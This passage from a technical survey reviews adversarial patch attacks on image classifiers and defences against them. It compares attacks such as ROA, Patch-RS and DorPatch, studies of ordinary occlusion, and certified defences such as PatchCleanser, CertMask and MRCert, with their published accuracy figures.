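Increasing the number of restarts from 3 to 30, at 100 steps each, also raises this classifier's error, from 18.1 to 33.0 per cent. The last two columns compare 3 runs of 1,000 steps with 30 runs of 100 steps, both of which take 3,000 gradients per image. The longer runs work much better on this classifier, slightly better on the one trained at a fixed position, and slightly worse on the one trained on noise. An evaluator with enough compute for only one kind of run cannot know in advance which will do better.

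A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. Under the moving attack with 50 steps and three restarts, error is 25.7 per cent after training at random positions and 24.4 per cent after training with four directions. Under the full test, the errors are 63.3 and 45.1 per cent respectively.

Moving the test patch, by contrast, makes less difference in the full test than in the short attack. It raises the error of the classifier trained at random positions from 16.8 to 25.7 per cent in the short attack, but only from 60.9 to 63.3 per cent in the full test. One likely reason is that 33 random starts already sample many positions.

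These results make it harder to rely on ROA scores, because Wu and colleagues used at most 50 steps to optimise the window's content. A classifier trained on windows could look robust at 50 steps and still fail at 1,000. Rao and colleagues' maps of vulnerable positions have the same weakness. For one image, 1,000 restarts found no successful patch against the classifier trained with four directions, but each run lasted only 10 steps.

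### Searching without gradients

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) searches for both the patch's position and its colours by trial and error. The attacker makes a random change, runs the classifier, and keeps the change if it reduces the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. In effect, the search maximises the margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

Their version for patches, Patch-RS, starts from a patch made of 1,000 random coloured squares. Four out of five trials recolour a square inside the patch, and the fifth moves the whole patch. At trial i of N, the attacker draws the horizontal and vertical shifts at random from −h to h, where

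$$h_i = 0.75\, s\,\Big(1 - \frac{i}{N}\Big)$$

and s is the image's side. On a 224 by 224 image, the patch can jump up to 168 pixels at first and hardly moves by the end. The long early jumps let it leave places where Rao and colleagues' two-pixel moves might get stuck.

Croce and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images to compare Patch-RS with Rao and colleagues' attack. The patches were 20 by 20 pixels and covered 0.8 per cent of the image. The gradient-free attacks could make at most 10,000 queries per image. One of them, from *PatchAttack* (2020), uses reinforcement learning to decide where to put patches.

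| Attack | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, with gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Rao and colleagues, gradients estimated from queries | 55.1% | 40.6% |
| *PatchAttack* | 46.1% | 49.0% |

On ResNet, Patch-RS came within three percentage points of the gradient-based attack's success rate, using a median of 438 queries. Gradients helped more when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. In that setting, with 40 by 40 patches and 50,000 queries, Patch-RS had a success rate of 55.6 per cent on ResNet, compared with 94.8 per cent for the gradient-based attack.

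Croce and colleagues also varied how often the patch moved. Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8 per cent of images against VGG with one move for every four colour changes, and on 76.8 per cent with nine moves for every colour change. Rao and colleagues' comparison of training compute on CIFAR-10 also suggests that extra colour steps helped more than extra trial moves.

Patch-RS could also serve as the gradient-free test that the SAT and Feature Scattering classifiers still need, and it has the advantage of also searching for the patch's position.

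### Learning where to put the patch

Li and Ji (*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, 2021) trained a generator network to produce the patch's position and content together, so the position need not depend on a test with a grey patch. They allowed fractional coordinates and computed each pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. The loss therefore changes smoothly as the patch moves, which lets gradients adjust its position. Once trained, the generator needs one forward pass per image. It attacked 470 faces in 2.8 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for guided ROA and 249 seconds for exhaustive ROA, excluding the generator's training time.

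The table gives the share of faces on which each attack fooled a naturally trained classifier.

| Attack | 1% of pixels | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided ROA | 37.5 | 62.3 | 84.2 | 99.6 |
| Exhaustive ROA | 38.3 | 64.5 | 86.0 | 99.6 |
| Generator, random position | 35.4 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| Generator, learned position | 46.3 | 76.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The generator beats exhaustive ROA by 12 points at 2 per cent, but they are level at 10 per cent, where almost any patch works. On road signs it never leads by more than 2.5 points.

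ROA's two searches differ by at most 2.2 points on faces and 2.1 on road signs. On CIFAR-10, Naseer and colleagues found gaps of 11 to 21 points for naturally trained classifiers. The gradient shortlist is therefore not always a poor guide on such classifiers. The larger gaps may depend on the dataset or on unreported settings.

Wu and colleagues' shared 5 per cent patch fooled the natural face classifier on about a fifth of faces. Exhaustive ROA, which fits a patch of the same size to each face, fooled the same type of network on 86.0 per cent of faces.

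Li and Ji then trained classifiers against the generator. Their sign classifier recognised 94.6 per cent of stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, compared with 90.8 per cent for DOA with the exhaustive search. Without an attack, the figures were 98.5 and 92.9 per cent. Against eyeglass frames, Li and Ji's method scored 94.9 per cent after 300 steps and DOA scored 85.9. But Li and Ji trained for 1,000 passes through the face images, compared with five for Wu and colleagues' DOA, so the gains may come from the extra training as much as from the better choice of position.

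Other methods work with less information about the classifier. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) learned a probability distribution over damaging positions instead of a single best one. The distributions were similar across models, so an attacker could learn one on a model they own and use it to guide queries to another. The attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) needs only the predicted label. It combines and mutates a population of candidate patches and keeps the best.

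Several recent attacks have gone back to choosing the position first. *IAP* (2025) looks for a place that is vulnerable and can hide large changes from a human viewer, then optimises the content. *InfraPatch* is a compromise, with its short trial runs at random positions. *InfraQR* rejects searching for position and content together because it would complicate the optimisation and make different patch designs harder to compare.

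Choosing only the position of a patch, with its content fixed, can be enough to fool a classifier. Kimhi and colleagues shrank two ready-made patches to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2 per cent of the image, and some position still fooled a standard ResNet-50 on about 70 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

The patch need not be on the object. *InfraQR* optimises a 37 by 37 pattern at the image's edge, covering 2.7 per cent of the picture. On 300 infrared images, the pattern cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, from 98.7 to 0.7 per cent. A related model, EVA-CLIP, was still 62.4 per cent accurate.

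## Ordinary occlusion compared with adversarial occlusion

ROA can hide evidence and add misleading evidence at once, so its success rate does not show which of these a classifier is vulnerable to. Plain occluders, whose content is not optimised, help to separate the two effects.

### Three levels of difficulty

The easiest test puts a plain occluder at a random position. A harder one puts the same occluder wherever it does most damage, and the hardest also optimises its content. Write x(m, d) for the image x with content d in window m, c for a plain colour such as grey, and 1[·] for a function that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracies at the three levels are

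$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{random}} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x(m,c))=y]\\
R_{\text{placed}} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{m}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x(m,c))=y]\\
R_{\text{optimised}} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{m,\,d}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x(m,d))=y]
\end{aligned}$$

For a given classifier and window size, each accuracy is at most as high as the one above it. The gap between the first and second accuracies measures how much an attacker gains by choosing the window's position, and the gap between the second and third measures how much they gain by also choosing its content. The first gap can be very large. If a grey 5 by 5 window causes an error at only one of its 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, testing one random position will miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time, but searching all positions will find it.

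Research on ordinary occlusion mostly measures the easiest level. Naseer and colleagues tried to measure the hardest level with ROA, but their scores are upper bounds because the search is imperfect. ROA's grey-rectangle search is at the middle level, but it is only a step towards the final attack. Printed patches at random positions don't fit the scale, because only their content is optimised.

### Plain occluders can mislead too

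Some experiments in *PatchAttack* test the middle level. A learning agent chose the positions and shapes of three grey rectangles on each image. On four naturally trained ImageNet networks, this cut accuracy to zero while covering 6.7 per cent of the image on average. A random search based on earlier work by Fawzi and Frossard covered 18.4 per cent, most of which was unnecessary with better positions.

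A flat colour adds some misleading evidence, so the paper's explanation that single-coloured patches remove information without adding any is only roughly right. When the agent could also choose the rectangles' colours, the area fell to 5.4 per cent. Coloured rectangles produced a wrong label chosen in advance on 26.5 per cent of images, compared with at most 0.1 per cent before the attack. Textured patches did so on 99.8 per cent, so texture adds far more misleading evidence than flat colour.

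In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found the same problem when they blacked out 16 by 16 squares of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its prediction often changed even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its wrong predictions had little relation to the object.

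The study compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which splits the image into square tiles and uses "attention" to weight each tile. A transformer can skip a tile, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a value for every pixel. When tiles were skipped, the transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. Training the ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out also removed much of the problem. A single grey window probably looks less like a crossword than scattered black squares do, but errors under a plain occluder still don't measure only the effect of hiding evidence.

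### Norm-trained networks under plain occluders

If norm training changes how a network classifies images with part of the evidence hidden, the effect should appear with ordinary occluders. Two studies tested this at the easiest level and got conflicting results.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They covered part of each test image with a square mask of 5 to 15 per cent of the image size. The naturally trained network kept 95 per cent of its clean accuracy, and four networks trained against faint noise kept 93 to 95 per cent. The masks reduced accuracy so little that any difference between the networks would have been hard to see.

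Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, placed a large dot at a random position in images from five datasets, sizing it to lower a naturally trained ResNet-152's accuracy by 10 points. Norm-trained networks lost more accuracy, roughly twice as much on a set of bird photographs and a set of animal photographs.

Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their calibration, which made every type of perturbation equally harmful to the natural network. Another likely cause is that the studies measured the loss in accuracy differently. Laugros and colleagues divided each network's score by its own clean accuracy. Gulshad and colleagues seem to have measured every loss from the natural network's clean accuracy, so their figures also include any drop in clean accuracy from norm training, which occurred on four of the five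 datasets. Together, the two results are weak evidence that norm training makes networks more vulnerable to occlusion.

The difference is much larger when an attacker chooses the position. *PatchAttack* also tested Denoise-ResNet152, which combines training against faint noise with layers that smooth the network's internal features. Coloured rectangles covering 0.48 per cent of the image, about 240 pixels, reduced its accuracy from 61.6 per cent to zero. For the naturally trained networks, the rectangles had to cover 4.1 to 6.2 per cent of the image. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that single-coloured strokes fooled norm-trained ImageNet networks in fewer queries than naturally trained ones.

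This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding evidence, because the agent chose the colours and the networks had different designs. Covering 240 pixels is unlikely to hide most objects in a photograph, so misleading evidence is the more likely cause. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could place the same grey window at every position on naturally trained and norm-trained versions of one network, then repeat the test with optimised content in the window.

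### CLIP models and grey occluders

Recent work on ordinary occlusion has compared model designs more than training methods. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of CLIP on 18 types of military vehicle, with about 50 photographs of each. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot" (without training on the task).

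They covered from 0 to 100 per cent of each image with grey, in steps of 5 points. A "slide" occluder spread from the left edge, "bars" were six vertical strips, and "grid" covered random cells of a 10 by 10 grid. "Rain" and "snow" were thin streaks and tiny dots. To summarise each accuracy curve, they used the normalised area under the curve (NAUC), which is the average accuracy over all the levels divided by the clean accuracy:

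$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}$$

A_i is the accuracy at level i, and there are n = 20 steps. The fairest comparison of designs is between a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP, which have similar numbers of parameters and the same clean accuracy of 34.8 per cent.

| NAUC, per cent | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
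| Convolutional (ResNet-50x4) | 38.2 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 72.2 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 60.0 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 54.5 | 74.8 |

The transformer leads by 22 points on snow and rain but by less than 3 on the slide, the occluder most like a single window. Both networks also perform best on the slide. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that scattered occluders corrupt every small neighbourhood that a convolutional network processes, while a transformer can use visible tiles anywhere in the image.

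The small gap on the slide agrees with *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of unusual conditions in natural images. Partial occlusion caused the largest drops of any condition it tested, and the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference.

Van Woerden and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with "linear probing", which trains only a final layer, and with full fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further on the vehicles. Fine-tuning appeared to make CLIP less robust as measured by NAUC. However, NAUC is the average accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and the comparison changes when the average accuracy is used instead.

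| CLIPA-ViT-L/14 | Clean accuracy | Snow NAUC | Average accuracy, snow | Average accuracy, all five occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 36.2 |
| Linear probing | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 48.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 58.7 |

Linear probing has a snow NAUC 18 points below the zero-shot model's, but the two have the same average accuracy under snow. Much of the apparent loss arises because NAUC divides by clean accuracy, which is higher for linear probing, as van Woerden and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some of the loss is real, since with 30 per cent of the image under snow, linear probing scored 43.1 per cent and the zero-shot model 49.1. Full fine-tuning was about as accurate as the zero-shot model, or more accurate, at every level.

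### Greying out the occluder

Real occluders are rarely plain grey. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered photographs of 196 types of car with cut-outs of vegetation, rubble and smoke, and with grey shapes. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy much more than the grey shapes did. Attention maps showed that the network's attention moved from the car to the textured occluders, but stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey.

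Their method tries to turn every occluder into a grey one.

1. Compare the image with clean reference photographs, one per type of car, and give each pixel an anomaly score from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a threshold that best separates high scores from low ones in that image, and paint every pixel above it grey.
3. Average the anomaly scores to estimate the severity of the occlusion.
4. Classify the greyed image with the model whose training range matches that severity.

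The last step uses several models, each trained on grey occlusion from zero to a different maximum. Each model performed best when occlusion was near its own maximum. The full method raised the area under the accuracy curve by 18.5 points compared with a model trained on images occluded by vegetation, and by 23.7 points compared with one trained on clean images.

The detector works less well as the occlusion grows. When vegetation covered 20 per cent of the image, the detector gave an occluded pixel a higher score than a visible one 95.6 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent coverage, the figure was 66.8 per cent for vegetation and 58.4 per cent for rubble, the latter not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

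Greying out an adversarial patch would remove its optimised content, leaving only a well-placed plain occluder, but Gijzen and colleagues did not test adversarial patches. The detector is also a neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could optimise a patch to mislead the classifier while keeping the anomaly scores low, or to make the detector grey out the car.

### Transformers under adversarial patches

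A classifier that tolerates ordinary damage may still be vulnerable to an attack. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained a transformer, DeiT-small, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical settings. They damaged some of the 196 tiles in each image, either with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur or with adversarially optimised content. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

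| Network | 32 tiles corrupted | 96 corrupted | 160 corrupted | 1 tile attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |

The transformer made about half as many errors as the ResNet under ordinary corruption, but twice as many when an attacker controlled a single tile covering 0.5 per cent of the image.

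Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. The weight that tile i gives to tile j is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

where Z measures how well the two tiles match and T is normally 1. Corrupted tiles get low weights, so the network largely ignores them. An attacker can do the reverse and optimise a tile to attract a large weight. Raising T evens out the weights, and this made the transformers more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. A network that processes tiles without attention was also about as robust as the ResNet, which supports the explanation.

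Part of the transformer's weakness depends on the patch being aligned with a tile. When the patch sat at a random position and overlapped several tiles, its success rate fell from 61.5 to 47.9 per cent, which was still higher than on the ResNet. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local regions, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

### Compositional networks

Compositional networks (CompNets) handle occlusion by design. An ordinary network first extracts features from each small region of the image. The CompNet then compares them with a template for each class, which records the features expected at each position, and with an "outlier" model learned from pictures without the objects. In simplified form, the score for class y is

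$$s_y = \sum_i \max\big(\log p(f_i \mid y, i),\; \log p(f_i \mid \text{outlier})\big)$$

where f_i is the feature at position i. If a region fits the outlier model better than any class template, it adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the answer. This limits the damage from strange content, but a patch can still hide a decisive detail or imitate a part of the wrong class in the right place.

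Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, attacked CompNets with the textured version of *PatchAttack* and with Patch-RS, neither of which uses gradients. They compared CompNets with a standard VGG16 network and with one trained on adversarial patches by Rao and colleagues' method. The patches covered up to 10 per cent of the image on PASCAL3D+, an object-recognition dataset, and 1 per cent on German road signs. The table shows the percentage of all test images still classified correctly, calculated from the paper's attack success rates.

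| Network | No attack | One textured patch | Four textured patches | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL3D+** | | | | |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| VGG16, trained on patches | 96.0 | 63.2 | 19.7 | 23.6 |
| CompNet | 98.2 | 90.5 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| **Road signs** | | | | |
| VGG16 | 95.2 | 9.4 | – | 7.0 |
| VGG16, trained on patches | 95.5 | 19.2 | – | 19.7 |
| CompNet | 61.7 | 47.1 | – | 34.6 |
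| CompNet, fine-tuned and combined with VGG16 | 93.0 | 33.1 | – | 22.5 |

On PASCAL3D+, the CompNet resisted the attacks far better than the network trained on patches, although the CompNet was trained without them. Splitting the same total area into eight patches raised the textured attack's success rate on the CompNet to 49.2 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent on the patch-trained network.

The road signs were harder because speed limit signs differ only in their digits, and the plain CompNet misclassified more than a third of clean signs. Cosgrove and colleagues corrected most of these errors by training the local features to predict the class and by using VGG16 whenever its confidence was above 0.95. But an attack that gives VGG16 a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 bypasses the CompNet. Under Patch-RS, the combined system beats the patch-trained network by only 2.8 points on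 1,000 images, which could be chance.

These tests don't include an attacker who knows the network's parameters. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, lists CompNets as an inherently robust design, but no white-box attack on them appears to be public. A simple gradient attack might not be enough, because where the outlier model fits best for every class, a small change to the patch alters all the scores equally and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Random search can stall for the same reason, so some of the CompNet's apparent resistance to Patch-RS may come from a failure of the search. A stronger attack could start from real parts of the wrong class, placed to match that class's template, and optimise from there.

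## Proving that no window of a given size can succeed

DOA makes a classifier harder to fool, but it cannot rule out a damaging window that every attack missed. For some images, a certified defence can prove that no patch of a stated size will change the classifier's correct prediction, whatever the patch's position and content. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

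An attack bounds the true robust accuracy from above, and a proof bounds it from below:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The first two can differ because an image may be safe even if the defence cannot prove it. All three figures must use the same classifier, patch size and definition of success.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tests one defended ResNet-50 on 2,000 German road signs, with patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. The proof succeeded on 60.0 per cent of signs, and the classifier was right on 85.7 per cent when attacked, so the share of signs on which no patch of this size can succeed lies between those figures. The upper bound is probably loose, because the attack targeted the undefended network and tried only one random position per sign.

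### Hiding the patch with a sliding cover

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slid a grey square over the image, much as ROA does, but to hide the attacker's patch. The patch might be 5 by 5 on a 28 by 28 image, for example.

1. Place a 7 by 7 grey cover at each of the 22 × 22 possible positions and classify every covered image.
2. Examine each 3 by 3 block of neighbouring predictions. If all nine give the same label, the block votes for it. Otherwise the block abstains.
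3. If all the votes are for one label, return that label. If there are votes for two or more labels, raise an alarm.

Suppose that on the clean image every block votes for the correct label and none abstains. The proof then has three steps.

1. The cover is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, so nine neighbouring covers hide the patch completely.
2. Under those nine covers, the patched image is identical to the clean one. The nine predictions are therefore unchanged, and their block still votes for the correct label.
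3. If any other block votes for a wrong label, the defence raises an alarm. If none does, it returns the correct label.

The argument assumes the attacker can control every prediction where any of the patch is visible, so it holds however the attacker computes the patch.

#### How large the cover must be

A cover m pixels wide can hide a patch p pixels wide from m − p + 1 neighbouring positions. If the defender moves the cover s pixels at a time, at least n of the positions tried in each direction will hide the patch when

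$$m \;\ge\; p + ns - 1$$

Minority Reports needs n = 3, which gives a 7-pixel window for a 5-pixel patch and a stride of 1. For larger strides, McCoyd and colleagues use a window of p + 3s pixels, which is one pixel wider than necessary.

The published argument has a gap at the image border. Only one of the 22 × 22 covers fully hides a patch in the corner, because the other eight would have to extend past the edge. The proof therefore applies only to patches at least two pixels from the border. These make up 400 of the 576 positions on a 28 by 28 image and 576 of the 784 on a CIFAR-10 image. Letting the covers extend past the border would close the gap but could lower certified accuracy, because more blocks would have to vote correctly.

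#### Certified results

In the full version, a block votes for a label if its average confidence in that label, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. A low threshold reduces abstentions, so the defence can certify more images. It also produces more conflicting votes on clean images, and each false alarm counts as an error. The table gives clean and certified accuracy for 5 by 5 patches at three settings. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing.

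| Dataset | Favouring proofs: clean / certified | Intermediate | Favouring clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 / 77.6 | 90.6 / 62.1 | 92.4 / 43.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | 85.4 / 84.3 | 93.0 / 69.4 | 93.9 / 42.0 |
| MNIST | 95.1 / 94.9 | 99.0 / 75.8 | 99.4 / 64.2 |

An earlier method by Chiang and colleagues, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any patch, but the ranges are often much wider than necessary. It had 47.8 per cent clean accuracy and 30.3 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Minority Reports certified far more images, partly because McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifier on images with a random square hidden. They found the defence extremely ineffective without that training.

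These percentages count an alarm as a success for the defense. An attacker who triggers an alarm on every image never causes a wrong answer, but prevents the system from giving any answer at all. This may be acceptable where a person can take over, but not in a driverless car.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) ran real patch attacks against several defences that raise alarms. For three of them, the gap between the share of images with a proof and the share that withstood the attack was smaller on ImageNet than on German road signs.

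### Recovering the right label

Other certified defences always return a label. BagCert and similar methods use networks in which each local score depends on only a small region of the image, so a patch can affect only a limited number of scores. For example, a 32 by 32 image has 576 overlapping 9 by 9 regions, and a 5 by 5 patch can touch at most 169 of them. If each region casts one vote, an attacker can move up to 169 votes from the correct label to one wrong label, so the correct label is safe if it leads by more than 338 votes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how BagCert and related methods improve on simple counts by excluding combinations of changes that no single patch could cause.

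Small regions limit accuracy, because some objects are hard to recognise from fragments. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, put the best clean accuracy of earlier certified defences on ImageNet at about 55 per cent. Their own method works with any classifier. It uses fewer, larger covers than Minority Reports, and applies them in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each cover in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
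2. Otherwise, take each covered image whose label disagrees with the majority and add every possible second cover. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

The defence certifies a clean image x with true label y if

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for every pair of covers } i, j$$

where each m is 0 inside the cover and 1 elsewhere. Pairing a cover with itself gives the single-cover case. With 36 covers, this takes 666 predictions.

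To see why the condition is enough, let m* be a cover that hides the whole patch. Under m*, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so its label is y and remains y under any second cover. If all the labels agree in step 1, they are therefore y. A wrong minority label cannot pass step 2, because adding m* changes it to y. If y is a minority label, the image covered by m* passes step 2 and the defence returns y. If y is the majority label, every minority label fails step 2 and step 3 returns y.

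One complete cover is enough here, so n = 1 and the minimum cover width is p + s − 1. *PatchCURE* (2023) uses the same condition and can also apply the covers to a network's internal features to save computation. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had 83.9 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

#### Where covers hide the answer

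The certificate fails if even one pair of covers causes an error. This is a serious problem on road signs, where a cover can hide the symbol that gives the sign its meaning. In the traffic-sign experiments, a normally trained ResNet-50 had 4.8 per cent certified accuracy, and a smaller network had 1.7 per cent. The smaller network's error was about 3 per cent with a cover at the border but 50 to 59 per cent with one over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate with this network.

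Training on images hidden by random pairs of the same covers raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0 per cent and the smaller network's to 53.5. Half the time, the trainer picked one of the two covers from the central part of the grid. The defended ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell slightly, from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent. Without this training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under real patches, from 76.6 to 74.6 per cent.

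### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser remains a strong benchmark. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several correct labels, still called it the state of the art for images with only one. The highest recent figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses one round of covers instead of two. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses up to four covers at once, so that it can also certify images that an attacker has already altered.

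| Defence | Dataset | Patch, share of image | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser, Greedy Cutout training | ImageNet | 2% | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5 | 75.5 (reported) |
| PatchCURE, tested in 2026 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.3 | 57.8 |
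| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| CertMask | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.8 | 96.4 (reported) |
| MRCert | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 97.6 | 67.4 |
| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | German road signs | 2.4% | 93.7 | 60.0 |

Greedy Cutout, the training method in the second row, comes from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). It trains the classifier on occluded images and leaves PatchCleanser's proof unchanged.

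CertMask's figures depend on its voting rule recovering the right label, which the published theorems do not prove. The covers are arranged so that exactly k of them, six in the main experiments, hide any given patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The theorems establish only how many covers are needed to hide every patch k times.

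The rule fails if the patch makes exactly six of the other covered images agree on a wrong label and leaves the rest correct. The correct label then appears more than six times, so the defence returns the wrong one. An attacker may find this difficult to arrange, but a proof has to rule it out. Until one does, 75.5 and 96.4 per cent are not established lower bounds, and the best ImageNet result in the table with a complete proof is 64.9 per cent.

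PatchCleanser's 89.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 is still far above the accuracy of any of Naseer and colleagues' classifiers under ROA. With a 5 by 5 window, which also covers 2.4 per cent of the image, SAT kept 56.4 per cent accuracy under the exhaustive search. A stronger attack could only widen the gap, because SAT's figure is an upper bound and PatchCleanser's is a lower bound. The comparison isn't exact, because PatchCleanser's images were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels before the attacker placed the patch, and PatchCleanser used a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet.

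#### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a deployed classifier receives unlabeled images, some of which may already have a patch. Zhou and colleagues showed that the usual two-cover check, using the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label, always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified image. One cover hides the patch, so the classifier predicts the correct label, which differs from its prediction on the uncovered image.

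MRCert separates the cases by testing different numbers of covers. When it certifies a received image, it returns the same label for that image and for every image that differs from it by one patch. If the received image has a single patch, those images include the clean original.

MRCert guarantees certificates for a clean image and all its patched versions only if the predicted label is correct under every combination of four covers. On ImageNet, 15.6 per cent of images met this condition at a patch size of 2 per cent, and 38.7 per cent at 0.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with the smaller patch. Among the images on which the attack fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent and PatchCURE for none.

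### Patches outside the certified class

Every proof so far assumes a single patch that fits inside one cover. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attacks that assumption with a patch made of pieces spread over the image, optimised to keep fooling the classifier when some of them are hidden. No single cover hides all the pieces, and those left visible can still cause the error.

PatchCleanser restored most of the accuracy lost to ordinary compact patches, but very little of the accuracy lost to DorPatch, even when both covered the same total area. Scattering the pieces was not enough by itself, since PatchCleanser withstood an earlier attack with separate stickers considerably better. Hiding one of those stickers often weakened the rest. DorPatch also worked when He and colleagues printed the pieces and stuck them on a photograph of a street sign.

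The attack does not contradict PatchCleanser's theorem, because the theorem does not cover scattered patches. But the classifier gave many of the attacked images the same wrong label under every pair of covers. Someone who ran the certification check on such an image, treating the predicted label as correct, would mistake the wrong label for a guaranteed answer. Xiang and colleagues had stated that their certificates apply to labelled test images and do not guarantee the answer for an individual image in deployment. MRCert does certify images in deployment, but its certificates rest on the same assumption about the patch.

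A defender can extend the proof to several patches by using several covers at once, but the computation grows steeply. With 36 possible covers, there are 630 ways to place two different ones. Certifying against a patch in two pieces requires checking about 198,000 pairs of these arrangements per image, and three pieces require about 25 million. He and colleagues tried a single-round version with two covers, which needed less computation but helped only slightly. They also tested a DOA-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which resisted small scattered patches better than a naturally trained one but had almost no advantage at the largest patch size.

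### Checking an unmodified network

A verifier tries to determine whether any window can change the classifier's prediction. It leaves the network as it is, unlike the defences above, which change how the classifier makes its prediction. The difficulty depends mainly on what the window may contain. Occlusion is *uniform* if one colour fills the whole window and *non-uniform* if each pixel inside it can take any value independently.

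Fixing the window's colour in advance, as in the grey-window test suggested for SAT, makes the check finite. A 5 by 5 window on a CIFAR-10 image then takes 784 runs, one for each position. Checking all 256 greys takes about 200,000 runs, and checking all 16.8 million colours takes about 13 billion. If the pixels within the window can differ in colour, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possibilities at each position, far too many to enumerate.

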